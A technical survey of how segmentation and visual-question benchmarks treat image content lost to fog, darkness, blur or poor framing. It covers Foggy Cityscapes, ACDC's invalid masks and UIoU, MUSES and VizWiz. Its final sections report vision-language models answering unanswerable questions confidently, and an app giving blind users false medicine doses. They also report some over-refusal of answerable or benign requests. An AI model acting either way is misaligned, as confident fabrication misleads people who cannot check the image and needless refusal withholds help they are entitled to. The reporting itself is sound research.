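Software can detect differences that people would miss, and synthetic fog makes this easier than real fog does. The formula multiplies the original photograph by t, including its camera noise, so the noise fades along with the pedestrian. In real fog, the camera adds its noise to light that the fog has already weakened. A model might therefore detect a person who is only one or two levels away from the fog colour in Foggy Cityscapes, but be unable to detect the same person in a real photograph.

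### The mask keeps the pedestrian

Sakaridis and colleagues removed whole pictures in which the added fog would look unrealistic. Sunny scenes have sharp shadows that look wrong in fog, so they kept only pictures with an overcast sky. They also required that the pixel from which the software takes the colour of the fog light be labelled as sky. These two tests reduced the 3,475 finely annotated training and validation images to 550. Neither test excludes individual pixels hidden by the fog, and the remaining pictures inherit their masks automatically.

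Sakaridis and colleagues train on pairs of clear and foggy images and write that, because both show the same scene, "recognition results should also be the same for both images ideally". This is a reasonable goal for a car 40 metres away, but not for a pedestrian 200 metres away in the thickest fog, because the foggy image no longer shows that the pedestrian is there. A model trained on that label learns to guess where people usually stand.

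A follow-up paper, *Curriculum Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data* (2019), again reuses the clear-weather labels for the foggy images. Its version of the dataset also uses the boundaries between labelled classes to shape the fog, so the images may contain faint traces of the labels.

An ignore region would have been easy to add, because the software already calculates t for every pixel and could mark pixels where t is below 5% as void. One objection is that t is calculated from unreliable distances. The stereo estimates contain large holes and severe errors, which Sakaridis and colleagues repaired by dividing each picture into about 2,000 patches and treating each patch as roughly flat. *SynFog* (2024) reports that the resulting fog still has holes and discontinuities. *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* (2019) avoids the problem by adding fog to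 computer-generated streets, where the distances are exact.

Errors in distance hardly matter for an ignore region, however, because t still measures how much fog the software applied. The bigger weakness is that t doesn't depend on an object's size or original contrast. A dark bus just beyond the 5% limit may still be a recognisable block, while a thin grey pole well inside it has already disappeared.

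Sakaridis and colleagues grouped the pixels of the 52 validation images by distance and scored each group separately. Training on synthetic fog helped at every distance, and it helped most beyond 50 metres. Beyond 400 metres most pixels are sky, which looks much the same with or without fog. A model could score well there by labelling everything fog-coloured as sky.

They also ran a study on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Participants saw two versions of the same foggy scene, some processed by fog-removal software, and chose the one more suitable for safe driving. None of the three fog-removal methods reliably helped. The study measured which versions people preferred for driving, but didn't test whether they could locate pedestrians or classify pixels.

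### What detectors found in the fog

Michaelis and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on clear Cityscapes images and tested it on three densities of this fog. Its AP fell from 36.4 in clear weather to 30.2, 25.1 and 18.7 as the fog thickened. They report the same clear-weather score for the full validation set, so they probably fogged all 500 images, including those the two filters would have removed.

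They then tried style transfer, a remedy that uses no fog. It repaints a photograph with the textures of a randomly chosen painting but leaves the objects where they are, which discourages a detector from relying on texture. They trained one detector on stylized images alone and another on the originals plus a stylized copy of each.

| Training images | Clean AP | AP at β = 0.005 | At 0.01 | At 0.02 | mPC on Cityscapes-C |
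|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 36.4 | 30.2 | 25.1 | 18.7 | 12.2 |
| Stylized only | 28.5 | 26.2 | 24.7 | 22.5 | 14.7 |
| Both | 36.3 | 32.2 | 29.9 | 26.2 | 17.2 |

Adding the stylized images raised rPC from 51.4% to 72.2% in the thickest fog and from 33.4% to 47.4% on Cityscapes-C. Training on stylized images alone gave higher ratios, 78.9% and 51.5%, but only because the detector's clean score was so low. In every column, its AP was lower than that of the detector trained on both sets.

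The new detector scored 7.5 points higher in the thickest fog using the same foggy pixels, so the original had missed evidence that was there, unless the new one is just better at guessing. However, the scores pool all distances, and the extra cars and people detected may all have been well within 150 metres, so the gain is very little evidence about the pedestrian at 200 metres.

Newer methods have surpassed the 2019 scores. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Object-Aware Domain Generalization for Object Detection*, raised mPC on Cityscapes-C from 15.4 for ordinary Faster R-CNN to 21.8. *GIFT* (2026) reaches 43.5 by slightly adjusting DINOv2, a large general-purpose vision model, and training on clear images only. *GIFT* reports AP at an IoU of 50%, so its figures can't be compared with those in the table above, but it lists older methods' scores alongside its own.

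| Corruption | Ordinary Faster R-CNN | *GIFT* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2 | 62.7 |
| Fog (generic filter) | 29.8 | 58.2 |
| Snow | 2.2 | 39.8 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.5 | 23.2 |
| Zoom blur | 2.1 | 19.2 |

The detector scored only 2.2 in snow, even though a large share of its targets had not disappeared from the images. Zoom blur is still the hardest corruption for *GIFT*, and nobody knows how much of that difficulty comes from information loss.

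Lee and colleagues warn that altering training images can damage the annotations, because an object with little colour variation easily loses the features that identify it. Their method calculates how much each object stands out and mixes more of the original image back in where an object is faint. They apply it only to training images, so faint objects in the Cityscapes-C test images are not protected.

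### When the score covers every pixel

The best-known study of segmentation on corrupted Cityscapes images is Kamann and Rother's *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models* (2019). They took most of their 19 corruptions from ImageNet-C and added more realistic versions of camera noise, lens blur and lens distortion. Their strongest version of DeepLabv3+, a leading segmentation model at the time, had an mIoU of 78.6 on clean images. The realistic lens blur lowered this only to 76.4, while fog lowered it to 64.1, Gaussian blur to 60.4, JPEG compression to 40.2, snow to 18.8 and Gaussian noise to 14.9.

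The figure for noise covers only the three mildest severities. Kamann and Rother left out the other two because noise lowered the models' scores so much, and they report no test of whether people could still recognise anything in those images. Excluding data for this reason is risky, because low scores can come from a weak model as easily as from an unreadable picture.

Gaussian noise at the same severity level was much harsher on Cityscapes than on PASCAL VOC. The measured signal-to-noise ratio was 6.8 on Cityscapes at severity 3, lower than the 7.3 on PASCAL VOC at severity 5. This is probably because Cityscapes images are darker, so the same noise is stronger relative to the signal.

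Under blur, errors increased most for distant objects, and the models overlooked people or confused them with riders. Cityscapes labels someone on a bicycle as a rider and someone on foot as a person, so the right class can depend on a few thin lines of wheel and frame. If blur removes the bicycle but leaves the body, "person" is the sensible answer, but the benchmark still scores every one of those pixels as wrong because it reuses the clean image's mask. Lost detail is a much less plausible explanation for one example in which the model also mistook large areas of road for sidewalk.

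Kamann and Rother changed the masks for only one corruption, lens distortion. It moves pixels, so they distorted each mask in the same way as its image. This kept the labels in the right place, but they had no procedure for removing a label whose object had become unrecognisable.

Corruption degrades predicted outlines of individual objects about as much as predicted boxes. Michaelis and colleagues ran Mask R-CNN, which predicts both, on Cityscapes-C, and its rPC was 30.5% for outlines and 31.1% for boxes.

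Later studies also keep the original masks. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* compares 76 trained segmentation models on four datasets and summarises each model by its lowest mIoU under any of 15 corruptions at a given severity. A worst-case score is useful to an engineer, but this one depends on whichever corruption lowers mIoU most, which may well be the one that makes the most labels impossible to establish. *Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness in Semantic Segmentation* (2025) instead uses an average, which amounts to rPC for masks and has the same ceiling.

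*Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation* (2026) tests Cityscapes segmentation with motion blur, low light and blanked-out rectangles that grow with severity. The rectangles remove all image evidence beneath them. If the scoring keeps the original labels there, a correct answer is a guess from the surroundings, and larger rectangles mean more guessing. The experimenters know exactly which pixels they erased, so they could leave those pixels out of the scoring without using annotators.

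No corrupted version of Cityscapes seems to exclude pixels because a viewer can't recognise them, and researchers still use the most heavily damaged versions. *CORE-MTL* (2026) reports that its model outperforms other training methods in Cityscapes-C fog, and presents this as evidence that the model separates the content of a scene from irrelevant variation. *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation* (2026) uses the most challenging version of Foggy Cityscapes to test models outside the conditions they trained on. Masks inherited from the clear images are especially awkward in research on uncertainty, because a model gets full credit for confidently labelling a pedestrian at 200 metres as "person" even when the picture no longer shows the pedestrian and the model should be unsure.

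## ACDC: marking what annotators could not see in real bad weather

A photograph taken in real fog has no clean original to copy a mask from, so annotators must label the foggy image itself and decide what to do with pixels they cannot identify. The Adverse Conditions Dataset with Correspondences (ACDC) records those decisions. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, who had earlier built Foggy Cityscapes, introduced the dataset in *ACDC* (2021).

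ACDC contains 4,006 images taken from a car driven around Switzerland: 1,000 in fog, 1,006 at night, 1,000 in rain and 1,000 in snow. They come only from stretches where the bad conditions were intense. The car drove every route again on a clear day, and software used the GPS readings to pair each of these images with a clear one taken at almost the same spot. Because the two spots never match exactly, the software can't copy labels from one image to the other, and an annotator has to compare them.

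### Two passes over every image

In the first pass, the annotator sees only the bad-weather image, labels the pixels whose class is certain, using the 19 Cityscapes classes, and leaves the rest blank. In the second pass, the annotator also has the clear image and the bad-weather video, and uses them to fill in blanks and correct mistakes. In one snowy street, for example, a patch at the lower right was blank after the first pass and was labeled road in the second, because the clear image shows road there. Pixels that are still unclear stay blank, and neither training nor scoring uses them.

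Software then compares the two passes and puts every pixel whose label changed into the invalid mask. The remaining pixels count as valid. Sakaridis and colleagues give the totals for the whole dataset in the supplement.

| Outcome of the two passes | Share of all pixels |
|---|---|
| Same label in both passes (valid) | 84.9% |
| Label added or changed in the second pass (invalid) | 7.5% |
| No label after either pass | 7.5% |

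Labelling an ACDC image took 3.3 hours on average, or about 13,000 hours for the whole dataset. At that rate, labelling the 37,500 corrupted validation images of Cityscapes-C from scratch would take about 124,000 hours, which largely explains why benchmark builders reuse the old masks. Even in ACDC, the second pass was limited to 20 minutes, not counting quality control. Annotators spent that time first on traffic participants and on distant or unclear objects, so they might have been able to identify some of the pixels they left blank if they had worked on them longer.

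### What a changed label records

A changed label is an imperfect sign that the annotator couldn't see something, because annotators also change labels to correct careless mistakes. If an annotator labels a sidewalk in plain view as road and fixes it in the second pass, those pixels become invalid even though they were easy to identify. In another case, snow may make the sidewalk look so much like road that the annotator confidently labels it road. The image has then lost real evidence and supports the wrong label. The mask treats both cases the same way as a blank that the annotator filled in later, and the published totals don't separate the three.

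A clear photograph can show that there is a building behind the darkness, but not whether a pedestrian was standing in front of it on the night of the first drive. Parked cars also come and go between visits. For anything that can move, the annotator therefore has to rely on the video, and if the video doesn't help, the object stays blank and isn't scored. An annotator who sees only blackness in the night image and an empty sidewalk in the clear one might also wrongly label the area "sidewalk" when somebody in dark clothes was standing there. Sakaridis and colleagues told annotators to be conservative in both passes, which should make such errors rarer.

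*Guided Curriculum Model Adaptation and Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation for Semantic Nighttime Image Segmentation* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2019) introduced the invalid mask with Dark Zurich, a smaller night-time dataset with 151 annotated images. Before seeing the daytime image, annotators outlined the regions they could identify. The mask therefore comes directly from their judgement, and later corrections don't affect it, which makes it a cleaner design than ACDC's for marking what annotators could not see.

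Two different people annotated each of 20 Dark Zurich images, and their invalid masks agreed on 95% of the pixels. About 21% of the labelled pixels in the dataset are invalid, so two people who each marked that share at random would already agree on 67%. The actual agreement is still good, but deciding which parts of an image are unreadable is partly subjective.

An extended version of the dataset has 201 annotated images. The training method in *Map-Guided Curriculum Domain Adaptation and Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation for Semantic Nighttime Image Segmentation* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2020) uses a model's predictions for the daytime image to improve those for the dark one. It also accounts for moving objects by giving the daytime prediction less weight where a car or a person seems to be present in only one of the two images.

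### A score with room for "cannot tell"

Ordinary IoU has no place for doubt. Dark Zurich introduced uncertainty-aware IoU (UIoU), which lets a model answer "invalid" instead of naming a class. For a class such as road,

UIoU = (TP + TI) / (TP + TI + FP + FN + FI)

Each term is a number of pixels:

- TP (true positives): road pixels that the model labels road.
- FP (false positives): pixels of other classes that it labels road.
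- FN (false negatives): road pixels that it gives some other class.
- TI (true invalids): road pixels that it marks invalid and that are in the invalid mask.
- FI (false invalids): road pixels that it marks invalid although annotators could identify them.

If the model never answers "invalid", TI and FI are zero and the formula is ordinary IoU.

In an example row of ten pixels across a snowy street, the first eight are road and the last two are sidewalk. Snow hides pixels 6, 7 and 8, so they are in the invalid mask. A model labels pixels 1 to 5, 8 and 10 as road, and pixels 6, 7 and 9 as sidewalk. The table gives the model's score for road and the scores for three variations.

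| Model's answers | Calculation | UIoU for road |
|---|---|---|
| As described, with no pixel marked invalid | 6 / (6 + 1 + 2) | 0.67 |
| Pixels 6–8 marked invalid | (5 + 3) / (5 + 3 + 1) | 0.89 |
| Pixels 5–8 marked invalid | (4 + 3) / (4 + 3 + 1 + 1) | 0.78 |
| Pixels 6–8 all labelled road | 8 / (8 + 1) | 0.89 |

Marking the hidden pixels invalid gives the same score as guessing all of them correctly, but marking pixel 5 invalid lowers the score because the road is visible there.

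The formula also gives a model a small reward for marking a mislabeled pixel invalid, even when the pixel is clearly visible. Pixel 10, for example, is a visible piece of sidewalk that the model labeled as road. If the model marks this pixel invalid as well as pixels 6 to 8, the score for road rises from 0.89 to 1 because the false positive disappears. The score for sidewalk stays the same because a false invalid lowers it as much as a false negative does.

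Segmentation models normally produce a confidence for each pixel, and a pixel counts as invalid if its confidence falls below a threshold. ACDC avoids choosing one threshold by calculating UIoU at many thresholds between 0 and 1 and averaging the results. This average (AUIoU) penalizes moderate confidence. If a model labels a visible pixel correctly with a confidence of 0.8, that pixel still counts as a false invalid at every threshold above 0.8, roughly a fifth of them. A model therefore maximizes AUIoU by reporting a confidence of 1 wherever annotators could identify the class, even if it is right only 80% of the time there.

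### DeepLabv3+ with and without doubt

Sakaridis and colleagues tested DeepLabv3+, which Kamann and Rother had used on corrupted Cityscapes, with three ways of setting its confidence. The first sets it to 100% at every pixel, which makes AUIoU equal to ordinary mIoU. The second uses the network's probability for its predicted class. The third is an oracle that takes the confidence from the true invalid mask and leaves the predicted classes unchanged.

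| Confidence | All conditions | Night | Fog | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% everywhere | 70.0 | 59.2 | 68.7 | 73.5 | 70.5 |
| The network's own | 67.8 | 59.1 | 66.4 | 70.6 | 67.9 |
| True invalid mask | 73.3 | 67.1 | 73.1 | 75.0 | 72.0 |

The all-conditions column comes from one network trained on the whole training set. Each of the other columns comes from a separate network trained only on that column's condition.

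Using the network's own confidence lowers the score in every column, although that confidence is still somewhat informative. On Dark Zurich, Sakaridis and colleagues plotted UIoU for three models at every threshold, and the best threshold gave each model about 3 points more than ordinary IoU. The models were therefore generally less confident where annotators couldn't identify anything. Averaging over all thresholds, including bad ones, can easily cancel a gain of that size.

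The gap between full confidence and the oracle is 3.3 points overall and 7.9 at night. A correct guess on an invalid pixel earns full credit in both cases, so the gap measures how much wrong answers on invalid pixels lower the score. The gap is about a ninth of the distance between DeepLabv3+ and a perfect score, or a fifth at night. Most of the shortfall comes from pixels that an annotator had identified from the bad image alone, so information loss is a weak explanation for those errors.

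Training makes a much bigger difference than the oracle. DeepLabv3+ scored 41.6 on ACDC and 25.0 on its night images when trained only on the clear images of Cityscapes, and 70.0 and 59.2 when trained on bad weather. Because the test images were the same, much of the first network's failure was model fragility, although some of the improvement may come from better guessing.

The oracle gap doesn't measure all the information lost to the weather. It excludes pixels that annotators never labeled, doesn't show how many correct predictions on hidden pixels were guesses, and is affected by errors in the mask. It also doesn't show that a real model could close the gap, because the oracle is given the exact locations of the pixels that annotators couldn't identify. Under the formula, a model could score slightly higher than the oracle, which Sakaridis and colleagues call an upper bound, by also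 assigning low confidence to its mistakes on visible pixels.

The results for single classes suggest which labels the second pass recovered.

| Class and condition | Full confidence | True invalid mask |
|---|---|---|
| Sky, night | 84.2 | 98.5 |
| Vegetation, night | 76.1 | 92.7 |
| Person, night | 67.4 | 70.2 |
| Person, fog | 53.5 | 63.2 |

At night, the oracle helps far more with sky and trees than with people. One likely reason is that a daytime photograph shows where the trees are but not where people were standing, so hidden people often never got a label. The gain for people is much larger in fog, probably partly because the video can show a person hidden by fog coming into view as the car drives closer. Annotators could use such video to label the pedestrian 200 metres away, whose label stays in place at every density of synthetic fog, and ACDC would mark those pixels as invalid.

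### Should a car guess where the road is?

Most researchers report ordinary mIoU for ACDC. This score counts labelled invalid pixels like any others, so a model gains credit for inferring that there is road under the snow and loses credit for marking the region as uncertain. The uncertainty-aware score gives full credit for either answer. Which score is better depends on what a car should do when it can't identify what is in a region.

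A car has to choose a path even when the road is hidden, which is a good reason to reward models for inferring what they cannot see clearly. Human drivers manage on snow-covered streets by following tyre tracks, lamp posts and rows of parked cars. If a system marks everything on such a street as uncertain, the steering software has no information to steer by. A network may also detect differences too faint for annotators to see, as in synthetic fog.

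It is hard to tell whether a network detects the night sky or infers it. DeepLabv3+ had an IoU of only 6.6 for night sky when trained on clear daytime images, and 84.2 when trained on nighttime images. The second network may have learned to pick up very faint differences, or it may have learned that the top of a street photograph is usually sky, and IoU credits correct pixels equally in both cases.

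The case for rewarding doubt is strongest where guessing from context fails. Context is a good guide to things that are nearly always there, such as the road under snow, but a poor guide to whether a person is standing on an unlit stretch of road. That stretch looks the same with or without a person, so the best guess is "road" either way. Sakaridis and colleagues argue that marking such a prediction as doubtful can help the rest of the driving system avoid the fatal consequences of missing a pedestrian. For instance, the car could slow down or rely more on another sensor.

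UIoU mainly rewards a model for marking pixels invalid where annotators were unsure, which isn't the same as identifying where its own predictions are likely to be wrong. Suppose a weak model can't recognise a pedestrian whom any annotator could see. If it marks the pedestrian invalid, its score for the person class is as low as if it had confidently labelled those pixels road, and it gains only slightly from avoiding an error in the road class. For a car, the difference between those two answers could be enormous. UIoU also ignores how much each pixel matters to driving. At night, predicting the invalid mask perfectly would gain DeepLabv3+ five times as many points in the sky class as in the person class.

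Neither score is enough by itself, so it makes sense to use the masks to report IoU separately for valid and invalid pixels, along with some measure of confidence. The IoU on valid pixels would show how well a model recognizes what is clearly visible. If a model also did well on invalid pixels, that would suggest it can infer the scene or detect things annotators can't.

### When annotators have to label the dark

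Without special rules for unreadable regions, annotators can mislabel them, as happened in BDD100K, a large American driving dataset. Of its 10,000 images with segmentation masks, 345 show night scenes, which annotators labelled using the same procedure as for daytime scenes. For the Dark Zurich paper, Sakaridis and colleagues inspected those 345 images and found severe labelling errors in about 70% of them, especially in dark regions. For example, sky is often labelled "building".

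A model that correctly recognises the night sky would be marked wrong on such images. A model trained on them may also learn to label black areas as buildings, and then score well when it repeats the mistake. Sakaridis and colleagues had an interest in finding fault with a competing dataset, and they don't report a second opinion on the 70%. But labelling sky as building is the error one would expect from an annotator who has to choose a class for a black area without a clear picture for comparison.

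This makes BDD100K's night labels worse than masks inherited from a clean image, which are at least usually right about the scene.

### MUSES adds more sensors

*MUSES* (Brödermann, Bruggemann and colleagues, 2024) extended the two-pass method to 2,500 images, 2,000 of them taken at night or in bad weather. The recording car carried an ordinary camera, a lidar (a laser scanner), a radar and an event camera, which records changes in brightness at each pixel. In the second pass, annotators could consult the lidar and event data, brightened versions of the image, neighbouring video frames and a clear-weather recording. Annotating an image took 4.6 hours on average, split equally between the two passes, so the second pass was much more thorough than ACDC's.

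MUSES annotators also separated individual cars and people, and could record that they knew a pixel's class but not which object it belonged to. In MUSES, 24.5% of pixels count as difficult because their class changed between the passes or stayed unknown. The corresponding share in ACDC is about 15%, counting both invalid pixels and those left blank. MUSES has a larger share of night images, and its annotators found night and fog the hardest conditions to label. Like ACDC's mask, the MUSES measure includes corrected labels as well as things that were hard to see.

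Because MUSES keeps the labels from both passes, Brödermann and colleagues could score the same model against each set. They used panoptic quality (PQ), which combines how many objects and regions a model finds with how well it outlines them. On the same images, a camera-only model scored 58.0 against the first-pass labels and 46.9 against the second. The 11.1-point drop comes from replacing labels that describe what annotators could see in the image with labels closer to scene truth. The second set has about one and a half times as many individual objects, and many of the additions are presumably small, distant or dark.

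Other sensors recover some of what the camera misses. A model that used all four sensors scored 53.6 overall, up from 46.9 with the camera alone, and 49.7 at night, up from 39.4. This strengthens the case for reporting uncertainty, since a car with a lidar can use its data where the camera image is unclear. *DGFusion* (2025), a later method for combining the sensors, also improves results most clearly at night, in fog and on distant objects.

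MUSES has its own uncertainty-aware version of PQ, and its results follow the same pattern as ACDC's. The camera-only model scored 46.9 with full confidence, 44.3 with its own confidence and 75.2 with confidence taken from the true difficulty maps. The gain from the true maps is far larger than on ACDC, partly because of the scoring rule. If a model misses an object, such as a car in the dark, but correctly marks more than half of the object's pixels as uncertain, the scoring program counts the object as found even though the model hasn't identified it.

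### ACDC scores since 2021

Scores on ACDC have risen a lot, mostly in ordinary mIoU. In 2021 the best network trained on ACDC's own labels, HRNet, scored 75.0. Brödermann and colleagues later reached 76.3 with a newer network, Mask2Former. Progress has been much faster for models trained on labelled Cityscapes images and unlabelled ACDC training images. The best such method in the original paper scored 45.7. *Ultra* (2026) reaches 73.0, and *Heuristic Self-Paced Learning for Domain Adaptive Semantic Segmentation under Adverse Conditions* (2026) reaches 72.9. A community leaderboard, *Domain Adaptation on Cityscapes to ACDC*, lists 78.8 for SoRA, a method from December 2024.

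Most of the rise from 45.7 to 73.0 must come from pixels that annotators could identify, not from better guessing under snow and darkness. For the three networks that Sakaridis and colleagues tested on all conditions, perfect knowledge of the invalid mask added only 3.3 to 3.6 points. The older models had therefore been failing to use evidence that was in the images.

Night is still the hardest condition for many models. *LiDSeg* (2026) reports scores of 54.9 to 56.0 for its models on the night images. HRNet reached 65.3 in 2021, though LiDSeg's design gives more priority to efficiency.

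Some recent work evaluates confidence without the invalid mask. *Semantic Prism* (2026) applies a model trained on Cityscapes to ACDC's 406 validation images and tests whether its confidence matches its accuracy and whether low confidence identifies its errors. These tests reward low confidence on wrong predictions, whether or not an annotator could have done better, which is closer to what a car needs. The model's average gap between confidence and accuracy was 8.5 percentage points, the lowest of those compared, but it still made some confident errors that its risk estimate did not flag.

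## VizWiz: questions blind people asked about their own photographs

VizWiz is a dataset of photographs that blind people took to ask about what was in front of them. ACDC's annotators could look at a clear picture of the same street before deciding that they couldn't label a dark patch, but a blurred VizWiz photograph of a soup can has no clear counterpart. VizWiz labels come from a simpler check, in which ten sighted people look at the photograph and question together and each either answers or declines.

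The photographs come from a phone app, also called VizWiz, released in 2011. A user took a picture, recorded a spoken question and received an answer, often from a paid stranger. Over four years, 11,045 people asked 72,205 questions. In *VizWiz Grand Challenge*, Gurari, Li and colleagues (2018) created a public dataset of 31,173 questions that users had agreed to share, the most common of which is "What is this?"

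Before releasing the dataset, the researchers removed anything that might identify a person. They also discarded 578 poor-quality photographs because they suspected, reasonably, that image processing could bring out private details that a person looking at the pictures couldn't read. VizWiz therefore has slightly fewer bad photographs than the app received.

### Two ways to decline

Gurari and colleagues collected new answers from workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Workers typed a brief phrase or chose one of two preset answers. "Unsuitable Image" meant the picture was too poor to answer the question, for example because it was all black or too blurry, and "Unanswerable" meant the image didn't contain the answer. In the paper's examples, "What type of soup is this?" received "Unsuitable Image" and "When is the expiration date?" received "Unanswerable".

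A question counts as unanswerable if at least five of its ten replies are "Unsuitable Image" or "Unanswerable", in any combination, which is the case for 28.63% of the questions. The label does not distinguish between the two replies, so finding out why a question was unanswerable requires checking the individual replies.

The instructions also told workers to give their best guess if they didn't know something, such as the breed of a dog. That makes sense when the picture is clear and the worker lacks the knowledge, but it also encourages workers to guess at a smudged digit. Workers marked whether they thought their answer was correct ("yes", "maybe" or "no"), which could help to separate what they read in the image from what they guessed.

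VizWiz shares its official procedure for scoring a model's answer with other question-answering datasets, as Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) describe in *Lost in Contrast*. The scoring program leaves out one of the ten workers' replies, counts how many of the other nine match the model's answer, divides that count by 3 and caps the result at 1. It repeats this with each worker left out in turn and averages the ten results.

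| Workers who gave the model's answer | Score |
|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 0.3 |
| 2 of 10 | 0.6 |
| 3 of 10 | 0.9 |
| 4 or more | 1.0 |

A model gets full marks if its answer matches those of at least four workers, while a question is labelled unanswerable if at least five workers declined to answer it. If six workers decline to name a soup and four write "chicken noodle", the question is labelled unanswerable, but a model that answers "chicken noodle" still gets full marks. A refusal can also get full marks if at least four workers gave the same refusal. When workers disagree, this is fairer than accepting only one correct answer.

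People score 0.75 when the scoring program compares one worker's replies with those of the other nine. Networks trained on an earlier dataset of good photographs scored at most 0.145, and networks trained on VizWiz reached about 0.47. Much of the improvement came from learning to answer "unanswerable". When Gurari and colleagues sorted questions by type of answer, 34.6% were "unanswerable", somewhat more than the half-of-replies rule gives. One network trained only on VizWiz scored 0.805 on these and 0.264 on the largest group of ordinary questions, so unanswerable questions supplied about 60% of its total score.

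### Bad photographs and missing content

Chiu, Zhao and Gurari (2020), in *Assessing Image Quality Issues for Real-World Problems*, studied the photographs separately from the questions. They showed each of 39,181 photographs to five workers, who could zoom in and rotate it. Each worker either described the photograph in a sentence or pressed a button to report that its quality was too poor to recognise the content, then ticked any flaws from a list. A label counted if at least two workers chose it, and by this rule 14.8% of the photographs were unrecognisable.

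The table shows how common each flaw was and how often a photograph with that flaw was unrecognisable. The last figures for framing and blur are calculated from other percentages in the paper.

| Flaw | Share of all photographs | Unrecognisable share of these |
|---|---|---|
| Poor framing | 55.6% | 19% |
| Blur | 41.0% | 26% |
| Needs rotating | 17.5% | 8.3% |
| Too dark | 5.6% | just over 40% |
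| Too bright | 5.3% | just over 40% |
| Something in the way, such as a finger | 3.6% | just over 40% |
| No flaws | 48.4% | 3.9% |

The two-vote rule can give a photograph contradictory labels. The shares labelled "poor framing" and "no flaws" add up to 104%, so at least 4% of the photographs must have both. For each of these, two of the five workers thought the picture was fine and another two thought something was cut off.

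Chiu and colleagues then compared the photographs with the answerability labels. They found that 28.7% of all questions were unanswerable, rising to 58.7% when the photograph was unrecognisable. The share was also above 28.7% for most of the individual flaws. Of the unanswerable questions, 30.2% came with an unrecognisable photograph. From these percentages we can work out how many of a typical 1,000 questions fall into each of the four combinations of answerability and recognisability.

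| | Answerable | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Recognisable photograph | 652 | 200 |
| Unrecognisable photograph | 61 | 87 |

A sharp photograph of a milk carton belongs among the 200 if the question is when the milk expires and the date is on the other side. A worker could describe the picture easily, and might not even label it "poor framing", because the whole carton is in view and the workers judged the framing without seeing the question.

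If someone photographs a can from so close that the image is a green blur, "What color is this?" still has an obvious answer, even though nobody can read the label or perhaps even tell that it's a can. This question belongs among the 61, but asking what was in the can would have put it among the 87.

Some of the 61 photographs may be labelled unrecognisable but answerable only because the two labels use different voting rules. Suppose 40% of people would be unable to describe a certain photograph, and 40% would be unable to answer the question about it. If workers vote independently, at least two out of five will call the photograph unrecognisable about 66% of the time, but at least five out of ten will call the question unanswerable only about 37% of the time. The photograph could easily end up unrecognisable but answerable even though the two tasks are equally difficult.

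About 70% of unanswerable questions came with a photograph whose content people could recognise, so a filter that used only the photograph would miss most of them. In the 2018 paper, a network given only the image predicted unanswerable questions with an average precision of 64.0, compared with 49.0 for one given only the question and 71.7 for one given both.

Standard measures of image quality did even worse. Chiu and colleagues tried five methods that score a picture without an undamaged original, and the scores for recognisable and unrecognisable photographs overlapped heavily. This may be because researchers had developed several of the methods on artificially distorted pictures. On COCO, PSNR could similarly give a good score to a picture with the pedestrian erased.

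### Current models rarely decline unless asked

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and text and produces text, so it can refuse a VizWiz question in its own words. To measure how often this happens, Zhang and colleagues tested nine open-weight models on 512 questions from the validation set, 166 of them unanswerable. The prompts contained only the question and the required answer format. They report detailed results for five models, all small by current standards at about 7 or 8 billion parameters.

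They also tried instructing the model to abstain when the evidence is insufficient, along with a new way of choosing each word, which compares the model's predictions for the photograph with those for a noisy copy and favours words that depend on what the photograph shows. The table gives the share of unanswerable questions that each model refused (recall) and the share of its refusals that were right (precision).

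| Model | Recall, plain question | Precision | Recall, with instruction and new method | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 23.5% | 92.9% | 78.9% | 52.2% |
| LLaVA-Mistral | 25.3% | 85.7% | 79.5% | 53.9% |
| MiniCPM-V2.6 | 10.8% | 94.7% | 68.7% | 64.0% |
| InternVL3.5 | 10.8% | 94.7% | 50.6% | 69.4% |
| Qwen3-VL | 16.3% | 96.4% | 70.5% | 66.9% |

When asked the plain question, each model answered about three quarters or more of the questions that people had judged unanswerable. The models were nearly always right when they refused; Qwen3-VL, for example, refused 28 questions and was wrong about only one.

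The instruction makes the models much more cautious, and Zhang and colleagues think it accounts for most of the extra refusals. With it, Qwen3-VL refused 175 questions, 58 of which were answerable, and its score for answers fell from 37.5 to 27.2. About 67% of its refusals were correct, compared with about 32% if it had refused at random.

Larger models may well do better on VizWiz, but commercial models also rarely decline unanswerable questions about other photographs. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026) tested eight open models and three closed commercial ones on unedited photographs, with questions written by another model. When asked the questions directly, the open models declined 11.4% of the unanswerable ones and the closed models 16.3%. When asked instead whether each question was answerable, the open models correctly classified 78.0% of these as unanswerable and the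 closed models 94.9%.

A model may detect that information is missing and still answer. He and Chen found signs of this in one small model, whose internal activations separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well even while it was producing an ordinary answer. They suspect that training rewards answering too much. The closed models' 94.9% is less impressive than it looks because they also rejected almost a third of the answerable questions.

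Prompt wording is therefore a variable in any test of VLMs on damaged images. A low refusal rate after a plain question may mean that the model can't judge the evidence, or only that the prompt didn't include permission to refuse.

### What a blind photographer needs to hear

In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) had 20 blind and low-vision people use an app built on GPT-4o for two weeks. The participants asked 626 questions. The researchers first decided whether each photograph contained enough evidence for an answer, and judged the app's answers for correctness only on the 549 questions where it did.

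The app gave false information in reply to 22.2% of those 549 questions. The rate rose to 34.6% for questions about text and graphics, where the errors included wrong medicine doses and cooking times. The app also refused 28 of these requests, mostly because it treated the content as sensitive. When text was unreadable, it gave a confident-sounding answer instead of refusing, which is nearly the opposite of what someone who can't check the photograph needs.

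Models make many errors on photographs that still contain the answer. In *It's trained by non-disabled people*, Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,859 VizWiz photographs of household products. Four researchers labelled the product, brand and variety, searched online when unsure, and discarded any photograph they still couldn't label. They then checked four models' descriptions by hand.

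| Model | No quality flaws | Flawed photographs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 98.5% | 74.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.7% | 71.7% |
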